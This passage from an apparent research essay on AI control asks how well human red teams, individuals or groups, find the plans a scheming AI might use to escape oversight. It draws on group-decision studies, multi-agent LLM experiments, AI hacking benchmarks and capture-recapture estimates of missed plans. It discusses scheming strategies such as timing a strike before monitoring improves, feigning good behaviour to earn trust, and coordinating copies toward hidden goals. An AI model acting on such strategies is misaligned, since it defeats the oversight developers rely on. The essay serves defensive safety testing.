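| Game 1 | 10 | 15 | 62% | 57% | 57% |
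| Game 2 | 4 | 20 | 32% | 13% | 32% |
| Game 3 | 3 | 18 | 39% | 24% | 49% |
| Game 4 | 4 | 8 | 75% | 72% | 70% |

Majority-rule teams bluffed less than individuals in all four games, and much less in the two where players lost the most by being caught rather than conceding.

Some of this caution was shrewd. In game 2, a weak player whose bluff is called with probability *q* can expect to score

−20*q* + 4(1 − *q*)

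Bluffing beats the −4 from conceding only if *q*, the chance that the opponent calls, is below one third. The opposing majority-rule teams called 42% of the time, so bluffing scored worse than conceding on average, and the teams were right to almost give it up. In game 3 the threshold is 29%, and opponents called only 19% of the time, so bluffing would have scored better. The teams still bluffed in only a quarter of cases and lost points through their caution.

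The one-vote rule had a much stronger effect on the second player's decision. Teams under that rule called 55% to 100% of the time, depending on the game, compared with 34% to 72% for individuals. At those rates bluffing lost points on average in every game, but their opponents, who played under the same rule, still bluffed in 32% to 70% of cases. Kim and colleagues write that teams bluffed less under the one-vote rule than under majority rule in games 2 and 3, but their published frequencies show the opposite. Individual members did vote to bluff less often under the one-vote rule, but because one vote was enough, the team could still bluff more often.

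Kim and colleagues also fitted a model relating both bluffing and calling decisions to the expected payoff of each option. In the model, when the two options had equal expected payoffs, individuals chose the aggressive one about 51% of the time, majority-rule teams 44%, and one-vote teams 82%. Teams under both rules responded about 1.5 times as strongly as individuals to differences in payoff, so they were better at recognizing when a risk was worth taking.

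Playing conditions may have skewed the comparison between teams and individuals. Each session used only one arrangement, and 88 of the 114 individuals played online during the pandemic, compared with 20 of the 220 team members. People may play more carelessly at home than in a laboratory. The comparison between the two voting rules is more reliable, since almost everyone under both rules played in person.

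### Seeing the game from the other side

An attacker who wants to avoid being caught has to predict how the overseers will interpret each move. Cooper and Kagel (2004), in *Are Two Heads Better than One?*, studied a game that rewards this kind of thinking. One player runs a monopoly with either high or low costs and chooses how much to produce. A rival sees the output but not the costs, and decides whether to enter the market. Entering is profitable only if the monopolist's costs are high, so a high-cost monopolist can keep the rival out by producing as much as a low-cost one would.

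Most players started by choosing the output with the highest immediate profit, without considering what the rival would infer from it. Pairs who could talk to each other learned to disguise themselves faster than individuals. In two of the three versions of the game, the pairs did at least as well as Lorge and Solomon's formula predicts for two separate people, a standard that groups solving puzzles usually miss.

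The biggest difference appeared when Cooper and Kagel changed the rival's payoffs so that imitation no longer worked, and a low-cost monopolist had to produce even more to prove its costs were low. Individuals who had played the first version adapted more slowly than individuals who had never played, but pairs with the same experience adapted faster than new pairs. In the pairs' recorded conversations, a key step was reasoning from the rival's point of view. Experienced pairs did this much more often just after the change than new pairs did in the same game.

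Conversation seems to have been necessary. In a follow-up experiment, *A Failure to Communicate*, players received advice from others but couldn't reply. Those whose advisers had understood the game did better, though still well short of the formula's standard. Many advisers who played strategically never passed the idea on, and many players ignored good advice. In *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in IRPD Games*, Cooper and Kagel (2022) also gave people a silent partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The silent partner made little difference.

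This is some of the best evidence in favour of red teams whose members talk to each other. It concerns judgement about an opponent, which brainstorming experiments don't measure. But the players repeated the game many times and saw how rivals responded, whereas somebody planning a single attack on unfamiliar overseers would get much less feedback.

A 2012 review of a wide range of such games, by Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher, concluded that groups usually come closer than individuals to the choices that game theory treats as rational. "Rational" here mostly means selfish and calculating, which is not the same as bold. Kim and colleagues describe an exception, an earlier experiment in which five-person teams cooperated more than individuals in some prisoner's dilemmas. In their own bluffing games, teams also came no closer to the theoretical solution than individuals did, although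 teams responded more strongly to payoffs.

### Lying together

Scheming requires deception, so a group's willingness to lie could affect which plan it picks. In 2021 Margarita Leib and colleagues published a meta-analysis of *collaborative dishonesty* covering nearly 11,000 participants. In a common version of the task, one person privately rolls a die and reports the number, a second person does the same, and both earn money if the numbers match. Nobody can check an individual report, but a match rate far above chance shows that people are lying.

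People lied more when their partners lied and as the task went on, but less when lying would hurt a third party. Leib and colleagues argue that helping a partner gives people an excuse to lie, while the wish to seem honest holds them back.

These are reasons to expect a cell to drift towards more deceptive plans over a long exercise, especially if one member proposes such a plan early. But the meta-analysis covers what makes pairs and groups lie more or less, not whether they lie more than individuals. Members of a red team also have permission to deceive. Someone who would hesitate to cheat an experimenter out of a few euros may readily invent a lie for an imaginary AI to tell, whether alone or in a group, so the excuse that a partner provides may make little difference.

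### Groupthink and its critics

The best-known reason to distrust a group's choice of plan is *groupthink*. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory in a 1972 book on foreign policy failures, including the Kennedy administration's Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. In Janis's account, members of a close-knit group can want agreement so badly that they stop looking at alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, overrate their chances and take excessive risks. A red team affected by groupthink would submit a bold plan that several members privately thought would fail.

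Critics point out that Janis chose cases that had already turned out badly. Cautious groups may seek agreement just as eagerly but attract less study. Laboratory tests of groupthink have given inconsistent results, particularly on whether close-knit groups are more prone to it. In 1989 Glen Whyte explained the same failures differently. He argued that the leaders saw every option as a loss, which made each of them willing to gamble, and that discussion then strengthened this preference. Kertzer and colleagues' results fit Whyte's account better than Janis's, because individuals in their experiments showed the same bias when deciding alone. Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne describe the opposite problem, which they call *polythink*, where members disagree so much that the group can hardly decide anything.

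The theory of groupthink seems most useful as a warning that members may not share what they know. Stasser and Titus's groups failed to share the facts that would have changed their minds, and a member who keeps quiet about a flaw harms the group's decision in the same way. The theory does not reliably predict whether a particular team will be too bold.

*Problems in the Use of Ad Hoc Structures in DOD Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Cummings, 1976), research for the US Defense Department, reviewed studies of temporary and permanent groups and concluded that temporary ones made more errors and coped less well with stress. When members disagreed, permanent groups came up with new options, while temporary groups altered the existing proposals until everybody could accept them. This is evidence against choosing testers who have just met as a way to avoid the dangers of close-knit groups.

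A team's compromise can be worse than either original plan. Suppose one member wants the AI to act at once, before the overseers improve their monitoring, and another wants it to behave perfectly for a year. If they settle on six months, the AI may lose the advantage of surprise without earning much trust.

Shapiro and Cummings admitted that much of their evidence was indirect and came from small groups in laboratories, and not all later results agree with it. Some of the winning picoCTF teams had never worked together before, and Lussier's army captains planned worse with their own classmates. New teams probably compromise more when they disagree, but the evidence that they do worse overall is weak.

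### When people play the AI

In a few exercises, people have played the AI itself. In the earliest well-known one, in 2002, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a text chat and tried to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to let it out. The first two gatekeepers did so. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and always played alone, so the results can't show how much the approaches varied or what a team would have tried.

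Recent tabletop exercises about a loss of control more often have participants play the people responding to it. In RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise, for example, participants played senior US officials facing attacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. But in games run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, participants play the AI systems as well as company leaders and governments. Whoever plays an AI system has to choose a strategy while the human characters react to it, which is close to writing an attack policy.

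Searches found no exercise in which individuals played the AI in some runs and teams played it in others, and no published comparison of the strategies that different players chose. The organisers of such an exercise would also have to specify what the AI wants. If one player imagined an AI that would sacrifice anything for a small chance of freedom and another imagined one content to wait, they would choose different plans even if they agreed about every risk. Without a shared goal, the results would reflect players' ideas about AI as much as the effect of teamwork.

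### One plan from five people

The voting rules in Kim and colleagues' experiment show how a group's procedure can change its choice even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical group of five attackers, everyone knows about the same two plans, one bold and one cautious, and votes without discussion. Each attacker has the same chance of preferring the bold plan, independently of the others.

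| Chance that each person prefers the bold plan | A majority chooses it | All five agree on it | At least one of five separate people hands it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 84% | 17% | 99.8% |

Majority voting exaggerates whatever most people already prefer. Requiring everyone to agree before the team does anything bold makes the team extremely cautious. The last column also shows the chance that a team would act boldly if any one member could commit it to the bold plan, as in Kim and colleagues' one-vote sessions.

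Discussion would change these figures. Polarisation should push the majority's share further from 50%, while a member who understands the overseers best might persuade the others to choose a plan that few of them preferred at first. Cooper and Kagel's results with pairs suggest that such persuasion can be valuable when players can see how their opponent responds.

A tester who receives a single plan from a team can't tell what the team rejected. In the first row, a bold plan that 30% of attackers prefer reaches the tester 83% of the time if five people work separately, but only 16% of the time if they vote as a team, even though both sets of people thought of it. If the tester assumed the team's cautious plan was the worst a scheming AI would try, they would never test the safeguards against the bold one.

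## Do groups of AI agents gain and lose in the same ways as groups of people?

A scheming AI might not work alone. Developers already run many *agents* (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) side by side. If several agents pursued a hidden goal together, discussion might narrow their ideas, as it often does for people. It might also help them combine what they know into plans that none of them would reach alone.

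### Three kinds of coordination

A coordinated scheming system could consist of copies of one model that send each other messages. Copies have the same training, so if one never produces a particular approach, the others probably won't either. They resemble a human team whose members all took the same courses and held the same jobs. They probably share a goal too, although a copy whose main goal was to keep itself running would have little reason to help the others.

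**Different models** could also work together. Their knowledge is more likely to differ, as in a team of specialists, but their goals may differ too. A model might not advance its own goals by helping another escape.

A single model could avoid both problems by attempting the same task many times, each time without access to its other attempts, and keeping the best plan. This is the closest equivalent to pooling the plans of people who work alone.

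How much extra searches help depends on why each one fails. Suppose a single search has a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen workable plan. The failures could come from bad luck or from a *blind spot*, a plan the model will never find however many times it searches.

| Why searches fail | 1 search | 4 searches | 20 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck only | 20% | 59% | 99% |
| Blind spot for half of all plans, bad luck on the rest | 20% | 44% | 50% |
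| Blind spots only | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A tester who ran one search per plan couldn't tell these cases apart.

Training can at least make AI attackers' attempts more varied. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reported that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. OpenAI's researchers trained an attacking model with a reward for differing from its own past attempts, and it produced more varied attacks that still succeeded. This should reduce repetition, but it can't add knowledge that the model lacks.

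### Which human problems carry over?

Production blocking mostly disappears, because agents can all write at once. Even when a designer makes them take turns, an agent usually starts composing only when its turn comes, so it has no half-formed idea to hold in mind while it waits.

Agents presumably don't worry about looking stupid, but they can learn to go along with whoever spoke last, because developers often train models on people's ratings and people like to be agreed with. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, and it could keep objections out of a discussion just as fear of judgement does. Free riding seems less likely, since agents don't need to save energy for other things, though an agent trained to finish quickly might accept a partner's half-checked answer.

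Fixation on partners' ideas should also occur in groups of AI agents, and might be worse than in groups of people. A language model's next words depend on all the text in its context, including suggestions from its partners that a bored person could ignore.

Groups of models also fail to share what only one member knows. Yuxuan Li and colleagues (2025) gave language models problems modeled on Stasser and Titus's student president task. Groups whose members each held part of the information were right about 30% of the time, compared with about 81% for a single model that had all of it. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, but copies working in different parts of a company would soon read different files and could then fail in the same way.

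Groups of people gain mainly by combining what different specialists know, but copies of one AI model don't have different knowledge to combine. In the earlier example, each of four people had a 30% chance of knowing each of three necessary pieces, so together they had a 44% chance of knowing all three. A broadly trained model with a 90% chance of knowing each piece would have a 73% chance of knowing all three on its own. Adding three copies wouldn't raise that figure, because they would lack the same pieces.

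### How discussion affects variety

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on variety. In the study, groups of agents, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3, wrote more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, agents with assigned roles talked for several rounds, then an editor turned the discussion into one proposal with a title, motivation, hypothesis and method. Every arrangement ran 50 times on each topic.

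Each session produced only one proposal, so the experiment measured whether separate groups made similar proposals, not how many ideas each group had. A tester who hires ten teams and asks each for its best plan also needs to know whether those plans will be similar.

The main measure was the *Vendi score*. Software represents the meaning of each proposal as a list of numbers and calculates how similar every pair of proposals is. The score is then

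exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, divided by the number of proposals. Fifty identical proposals would score 1, and fifty with nothing in common would score 50. A score of 8 therefore means roughly as much variety as eight completely different proposals. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, their majority view matched the Vendi score 87% of the time. Chen and colleagues also measured the average distance in meaning between pairs of proposals.

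| Roles in the group | Vendi score | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Early-career researchers working as equals | 8.08 | 0.311 |
| A senior expert directing juniors | 6.93 | 0.296 |
| A hierarchy of senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 | 0.272 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 | 0.285 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 0.225 |

AI agents told to act as experts from different fields produced the least variety. Chen and colleagues suggest that they settled on safe generalities. The agents were all one model with different instructions, so one could talk like a physicist without knowing anything that the "biologist" didn't. The result may therefore not hold for red teams that mix people from different fields.

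The experts' proposals scored highest for quality, at 8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88 for the early-career equals. However, DeepSeek-V3 also judged the proposals, and its scores may have been biased towards its own version of expert writing.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the loss of variety to authority, and say that groups with a senior leader lost almost as much of it as groups without roles. Their scores don't fit this well, since the groups with a leader came second on both measures. In another test, where everyone spoke as equals, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones. They conclude that the combination of expertise and hierarchy reduces variety. The scores clearly support only the first and last places in the ranking.

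Larger groups of agents added little variety. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the Vendi score, which measures variety, rose about 6%, from about 3.1 to 3.3. The score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but this ratio makes larger groups look worse than they are, because a group of seven still wrote only one proposal per session.

Changing who could read what made more difference. Groups whose members wrote down ideas before seeing anyone else's, as in the nominal group technique, started with the most variety. Groups that split into random subgroups each round recovered some variety midway, and their members kept criticising each other the longest. This fits the evidence from human groups, which favours starting alone and limiting contact.

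Not every model responded in the same way. Subgroups appeared to reduce variety for o1-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, although the assigned roles also differed in that comparison. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, produced a narrow range of proposals under every arrangement. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that the collapse comes mainly from how agents interact rather than from the models. GPT-5.1's training seems to have limited the variety of its proposals however the group was arranged.

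The comparison of roles also lacks the most important control, a set of agents that worked separately throughout. The scores therefore show which groups lost less variety, but not whether any group did better than individuals whose ideas were pooled. Chen and colleagues also don't assume that their results apply to other tasks. An attack plan has to work against a particular system, and their baseline tests found less variety in physics and policy tasks, where facts or consensus constrain the answers more.

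### Giving agents different roles

An earlier experiment did include agents that never communicated. In *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming*, Straub, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of agents how new technology could improve the training of medical professionals. Each agent had a *persona*, a description of who it was supposed to be. The pairs worked either separately, together, or separately for the first third of their turns and then together.

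Software sorted the ideas into clusters by meaning and checked how well the clusters matched the agents that wrote them. A score of 1 would mean each cluster contained only one agent's ideas. A score of about 0.5 means the clusters are almost unrelated to which agent wrote the ideas.

| Pair | Apart | Together | Apart, then together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Doctor and nurse | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
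| Doctor and virtual-reality engineer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Dentist and iPhone software engineer | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Agents with unrelated personas had more distinct ideas, and conversation made those ideas more similar. Straub and colleagues conclude that dissimilar personas widen the range of ideas, but their lists of themes suggest otherwise. The two generalists covered ten themes in every arrangement, while the doctor and engineer covered eight when apart and seven in the other two arrangements. The comparison is loose because the two pairs had different lists of themes. Still, two agents can have very different ideas and leave most of the possible ideas unexplored.

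GPT-5 rated the doctor's and engineer's ideas as more novel and more detailed than the generalists'. Ideas from pairs that worked separately before meeting scored best overall. With one question and about thirty ideas per arrangement, small differences mean little. But the combined results suggest that in automated red-teaming, telling one copy of a model to think like a network engineer and another like an auditor should reduce overlap between their plans and add detail. It may also limit each copy to the plans that everybody associates with that job.

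### Do different models think differently?

A system that combined different models could avoid the blind spots that copies of one model share, if the models really differ. Their answers to open-ended questions differ less than one might expect. When Straub and colleagues repeated their brainstorming with models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google, the five main themes from all four included touch feedback for the doctor and engineer, and augmented reality for teaching anatomy for the generalists.

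In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) found that different models gave much more similar answers to standard creativity tests than different people did.

Different models also tend to make the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If that trend has continued, the most capable models would be the least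 useful for catching each other's mistakes.

Results on hacking problems are slightly more hopeful. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 50 capture-the-flag problems. The best, Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 38, and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 32. But Gemini solved one more problem than Claude in each of two categories (eight to seven and two to one), so it solved at least two that Claude missed. Together, the pair therefore solved at least 40. They could have solved all 50, since the category totals don't show how many problems both models solved.

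Each model had only one attempt at each problem, so a second attempt by Claude might have solved the same two problems. A fair test of mixed models would compare one attempt by each of two different models with two attempts by the better one. These 2025 models are well behind today's, but Shao and colleagues could run the same comparison on newer ones.

### Simulated teams in a wargame

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared how boldly human teams and language models act in a crisis. They gave teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same crisis. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive.

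The results also depended on whether a model decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion among the team's members. Lamparth and colleagues describe those discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the teams did.

These models are long out of date, and newer ones may argue more convincingly. But the result shows why human findings about group boldness might not apply to copies. Polarisation and voting rules matter because people start with different preferences. In the earlier example, five independent attackers who each had a 30% chance of preferring the bold plan chose it by majority vote 16% of the time. Five copies that always agreed would choose it 30% of the time under any voting rule, the same as a single copy.

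### How capable are AI attackers now?

Even a narrow range of ideas may be enough for a very capable attacker. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published results from its hardest simulated company network, called Zero Energy. Earlier networks of this kind contained a weak route that the designers had planted for models to find. This one had none. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the outcomes for two new OpenAI models and an older one:

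| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models worked without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model also had the advantages of no security team watching and a head start from a setup error. The lack of a security team matters most for an escape plan, because a scheming AI has to avoid notice as well as break in. All twelve successes could also have used the same route.

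The same generation of models still fails often in other tests. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 problems based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still left 62% of the problems unsolved.

NeuroGrid, a contest held on the training platform Hack The Box in November 2025, compared human and AI teams on 36 problems over 72 hours. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that AI teams solved problems at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field, but at 1.69 times among the top 5%. One human team solved all 36 problems, while the best AI team solved 32.

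Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* explains that people oversaw the "AI teams", so they weren't purely AI. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* also counts 958 human teams but only 120 AI teams that attempted at least one problem. If both kinds of team had been equally good, the best team would still have been human 89% of the time. The human win is therefore weak evidence of which kind of team was stronger in general, though it shows that the best people could finish a combination of problems that no AI team of the time finished.

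Even this comparison may not be possible in later contests, because it will be increasingly hard to find skilled attackers who compete without AI. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security. The strongest human teams had added agents to the way they already worked.

### Do human teams set a lower bound?

Red teams can try only a small part of what a capable AI might try. One response is to treat their results as a lower bound, on the assumption that a coordinated scheming AI would find any plan that a few people found in two weeks, and probably others. Searches are cheap enough to make this plausible. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred attempts at a network like Zero Energy would come to about $17,000.

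The modest version of the argument is that the AI would find at least as many workable plans as the people did. The ambitious version is that it would find every plan on the people's list. An AI could easily do the first without doing the second, just as Chloe found more plans than Dev in the opening example but missed his best one.

The best evidence against the ambitious version comes from a 24-hour university contest with 17 new problems. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, entered four kinds of autonomous agent and ran each on three Claude models. The best combination solved 12 problems for about $96 and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams.

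Its developers then returned to the five problems it had missed and let a person give it occasional hints. It solved two more and reached 5,700 points, enough for first place. Easy problems were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, so the extra 800 points must have come from one easy problem and one medium one. The agent had therefore outscored nearly every human team while failing two problems that the organisers rated easy or medium. On one of them, it had spent its whole budget trying to fix a fault in its working environment, and it solved the problem after a person told it to try something else.

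Tang and colleagues also found that problems that were hard for people weren't always hard for agents, and vice versa. Agents did better at cryptography and forensics, while people did better at reverse engineering. The human teams had an AI assistant available, so their results don't measure human ability alone. Still, an agent can outperform nearly all the people it is compared with and miss things that people find.

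What each side knows about the safeguards also affects the lower bound. If the organisers tell a red team how the monitoring works, but the AI would have to work this out, the people may find plans that the AI has no way of finding. Conversely, an AI that has worked inside the company for months could know details that no outside contractor has seen. To draw conclusions about AIs from human results, a tester has to give the people and the AI roughly the same information.

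If the ambitious version is wrong, a developer who acts on it loses only the engineering time needed to fix a weakness that a scheming AI would have missed. A developer makes a much worse mistake by treating the human results as an upper bound and assuming that no AI will find a plan that people missed. The AI Security Institute spent five months designing and securing Zero Energy with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

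The reply that people may find plans an AI would miss also won't hold for long. An evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded that the model couldn't break into Zero Energy, but the model's successors broke in on every completed run. A plan that only human attackers can find today still belongs on the developer's list, because the next model may find it too.

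## How can testers estimate the plans that nobody has found?

Nobody can count the plans missing from a list of attacks, but the overlap between several people's lists gives a clue to how many there are. Biologists use overlap in the same way to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some deer, mark them and let them go, then catch some more a few days later. The fewer marked deer in the second catch, the more of the herd they have probably missed. This method is called *capture–recapture*. Its simplest formula estimates the size of the herd by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals in both.

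Each attacker's list can serve as one catch. If two people each list 20 plans and have 10 in common, the formula gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40 plans in total. If they have only two in common, it gives 200.

### Plans that only one person found

With more than two people, the plans that few of them found are the most informative. Suppose five people work separately and list 70 plans in total, 40 of them distinct. Of those 40 plans, 22 appear on one list, 8 on two and 10 on three or more.

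On average, each of the five people supplied 22/5 = 4.4 plans that the other four missed. A sixth person of similar skill should therefore add about 4.4 new plans, or slightly fewer, because a new plan would have to be missing from five lists instead of four.

This is a form of *Good–Turing estimation*, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War. They estimated the chance that the next observation would be of a new kind as the share of observations so far whose kind had occurred exactly once. Here that share is 22 of 70 entries, or about 31%. The average list has 14 entries, and that share of 14 is again 4.4.

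The method's mathematical guarantee is too weak to help with so little data. The formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that an estimate from 70 independent observations is within 62 percentage points of the truth. Guaranteeing an estimate within 10 points would take about 2,600 observations. The real error is usually much smaller than the guarantee allows, but a tester with five lists can't be sure of that.

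To estimate the total number of plans, and not just what the next person would add, a tester can use *Chao2*, named after the statistician Anne Chao:

*D* + ((*m* − 1)/*m*) × *Q*₁² / (2*Q*₂)

Here *D* is the number of distinct plans found, *m* is the number of people, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the numbers of plans on exactly one list and exactly two lists. In the example, the estimate is 40 + (4/5) × 22² / (2 × 8), or about 64 plans. The testers have probably missed at least 24 plans, so their coverage is probably no better than 62%.

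The formula is easiest to understand if every rare plan has the same chance of appearing on anyone's list. The ratio of plans on no list to plans on exactly one list is then a fixed fraction of the ratio of plans on exactly one list to plans on exactly two. With five people, that fraction is two fifths. There are 2.75 times as many plans on one list as on two, so there should be 1.1 times as many plans on no list as on one, or 24 missing plans.

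The figure is a minimum because more plans will be missing than it predicts if some are harder to think of than others. *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling for Domain-Specific Supplier Discovery via a Web–Knowledge–Web Pipeline* (2026) gives an example from a program that searched the web for companies. As the number of companies found rose from 420 to 664, a closely related estimate of the total rose from 2,897 to 4,042.

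### What happens when attackers share notes

Now suppose the same five people share notes before they write their lists.

| | Worked separately | Shared notes first |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct plans found | 40 | 30 |
| Plans on one list | 22 | 5 |
| Plans on two lists | 8 | 5 |
| New plans expected from a sixth person | 4.4 | 1 |
| Chao2 estimate of all plans | 64 | 32 |
| Apparent coverage | 62% | 94% |

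In the second column, the group appears to have found nearly all the plans, although it found ten fewer. If at least 64 plans exist, it found at most 47% of them. The method assumes that few plans remain when people's lists overlap, but these lists overlap because everyone read the same notes. A sixth person who had read the notes might add only one plan, while someone who had never seen them could add many more.

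Dividing the work causes the opposite error. If each of the five searches covers a different area and lists eight plans, no plan appears twice and the formula divides by zero. A corrected version avoids this but estimates a total of 664 plans, even if the 40 listed are the only ones.

People can also produce similar lists without meeting, because they took the same course or read the same public collection of jailbreaks. Copies of one AI model share blind spots, so their lists could also be similar and make a search look complete.

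The estimate looks normal even when these problems make it badly wrong, so Theodoro (2026) concludes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that users have to check how the lists came about. Theodoro tested capture–recapture on incomplete sets of computer records whose true total was known. With two lists that tended to lose records at the same moments, the estimate's 95% range contained the true total in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a list of a different kind raised that to 269.

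### Tests on software with known faults

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's first use in software inspection to 1992. Lawrence Votta, who questioned the value of inspection meetings, helped introduce it. He and his colleagues didn't know how many faults their documents contained, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

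*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) reports a better test. The researchers used eight versions of software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Six to eight professionals had inspected each version separately. The researchers then applied six estimators to every combination of two or more inspectors.

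Most of the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme estimates. Chao's estimators, including the one behind Chao2, were typically closest to the true number but were occasionally far off, and one estimate from three inspectors was 15 times too high. Briand and colleagues recommended a steadier alternative called the *jackknife*, though with three inspectors its estimates were typically 27% too low.

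Handbooks for biologists recommend at least five catches, and preferably seven or ten. Five attackers is therefore close to the minimum, so the 64 in the example is a rough figure.

In another experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried to correct for low estimates by treating easy and hard faults separately. According to Briand and colleagues, the participants searched a text for spelling and grammar mistakes. One way of separating the faults improved the estimates but left them too low, and another made them too high.

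A low estimate is more dangerous than a high one, because it may lead testers to stop searching too soon. Asking people how much they think they have found may be a useful check. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors' own guesses had a median error of zero. But inspectors usually know the kind of document they are reading, and attackers facing a new safeguard may have much less idea of what they missed.

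### Tests in fuzzing

The other main testing ground is *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to see what goes wrong. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated fuzzing like a survey of insects in a rainforest, with each behaviour of the program as a species. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months. Estimates based on rare behaviours were reasonably accurate, and they improved the longer the fuzzer ran.

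But most modern fuzzers learn from what they find, so the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. The standard methods require that chance to stay the same. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem *adaptive bias* and proposes new estimators to deal with it. However, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) still describes adaptive bias as an obstacle to accurate estimates. Attackers who build on their own or each other's successes create much the same problem.

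Estimates in fuzzing often err in the opposite direction from those in inspection. Existing estimators frequently overestimate how much code a fuzzer can reach, according to *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (2026), also by Attanayake and colleagues. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that Good–Turing overestimates the remaining risk because parts of a program depend on each other. For example, reaching one function may let the fuzzer reach everything that function calls. Attack plans can also depend on each other, when one discovery makes several plans possible. Testers therefore can't assume that their estimate of the missing plans is always a bit low and add a standard correction.

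Newer formulas may improve these estimates somewhat. In simulations, *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) found that newer methods were much better than Chao's estimator and the jackknife at predicting how many new kinds a further sample would contain. But testers can't use a better formula to determine whether the attackers discussed their plans with each other.

Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose checking an estimate by regrouping the data behind it. Researchers usually divide a fuzzer's run into blocks of fixed length, such as 15 minutes, and treat each block as one sample. Since the length is arbitrary, switching to 60-minute blocks shouldn't change the estimate much. A tester with ten attackers could similarly compare the estimate from their ten separate lists of plans with the estimate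 after merging the lists into five pairs. A large difference would be a reason to distrust both estimates, but agreement wouldn't prove them right, because a blind spot that all ten attackers share affects both equally.

### New people or more hours?

The 4.4 plans expected from a sixth person are worth paying for only if the original five wouldn't find more than that in the same extra time. The best-known evidence on this comes from bug bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne.

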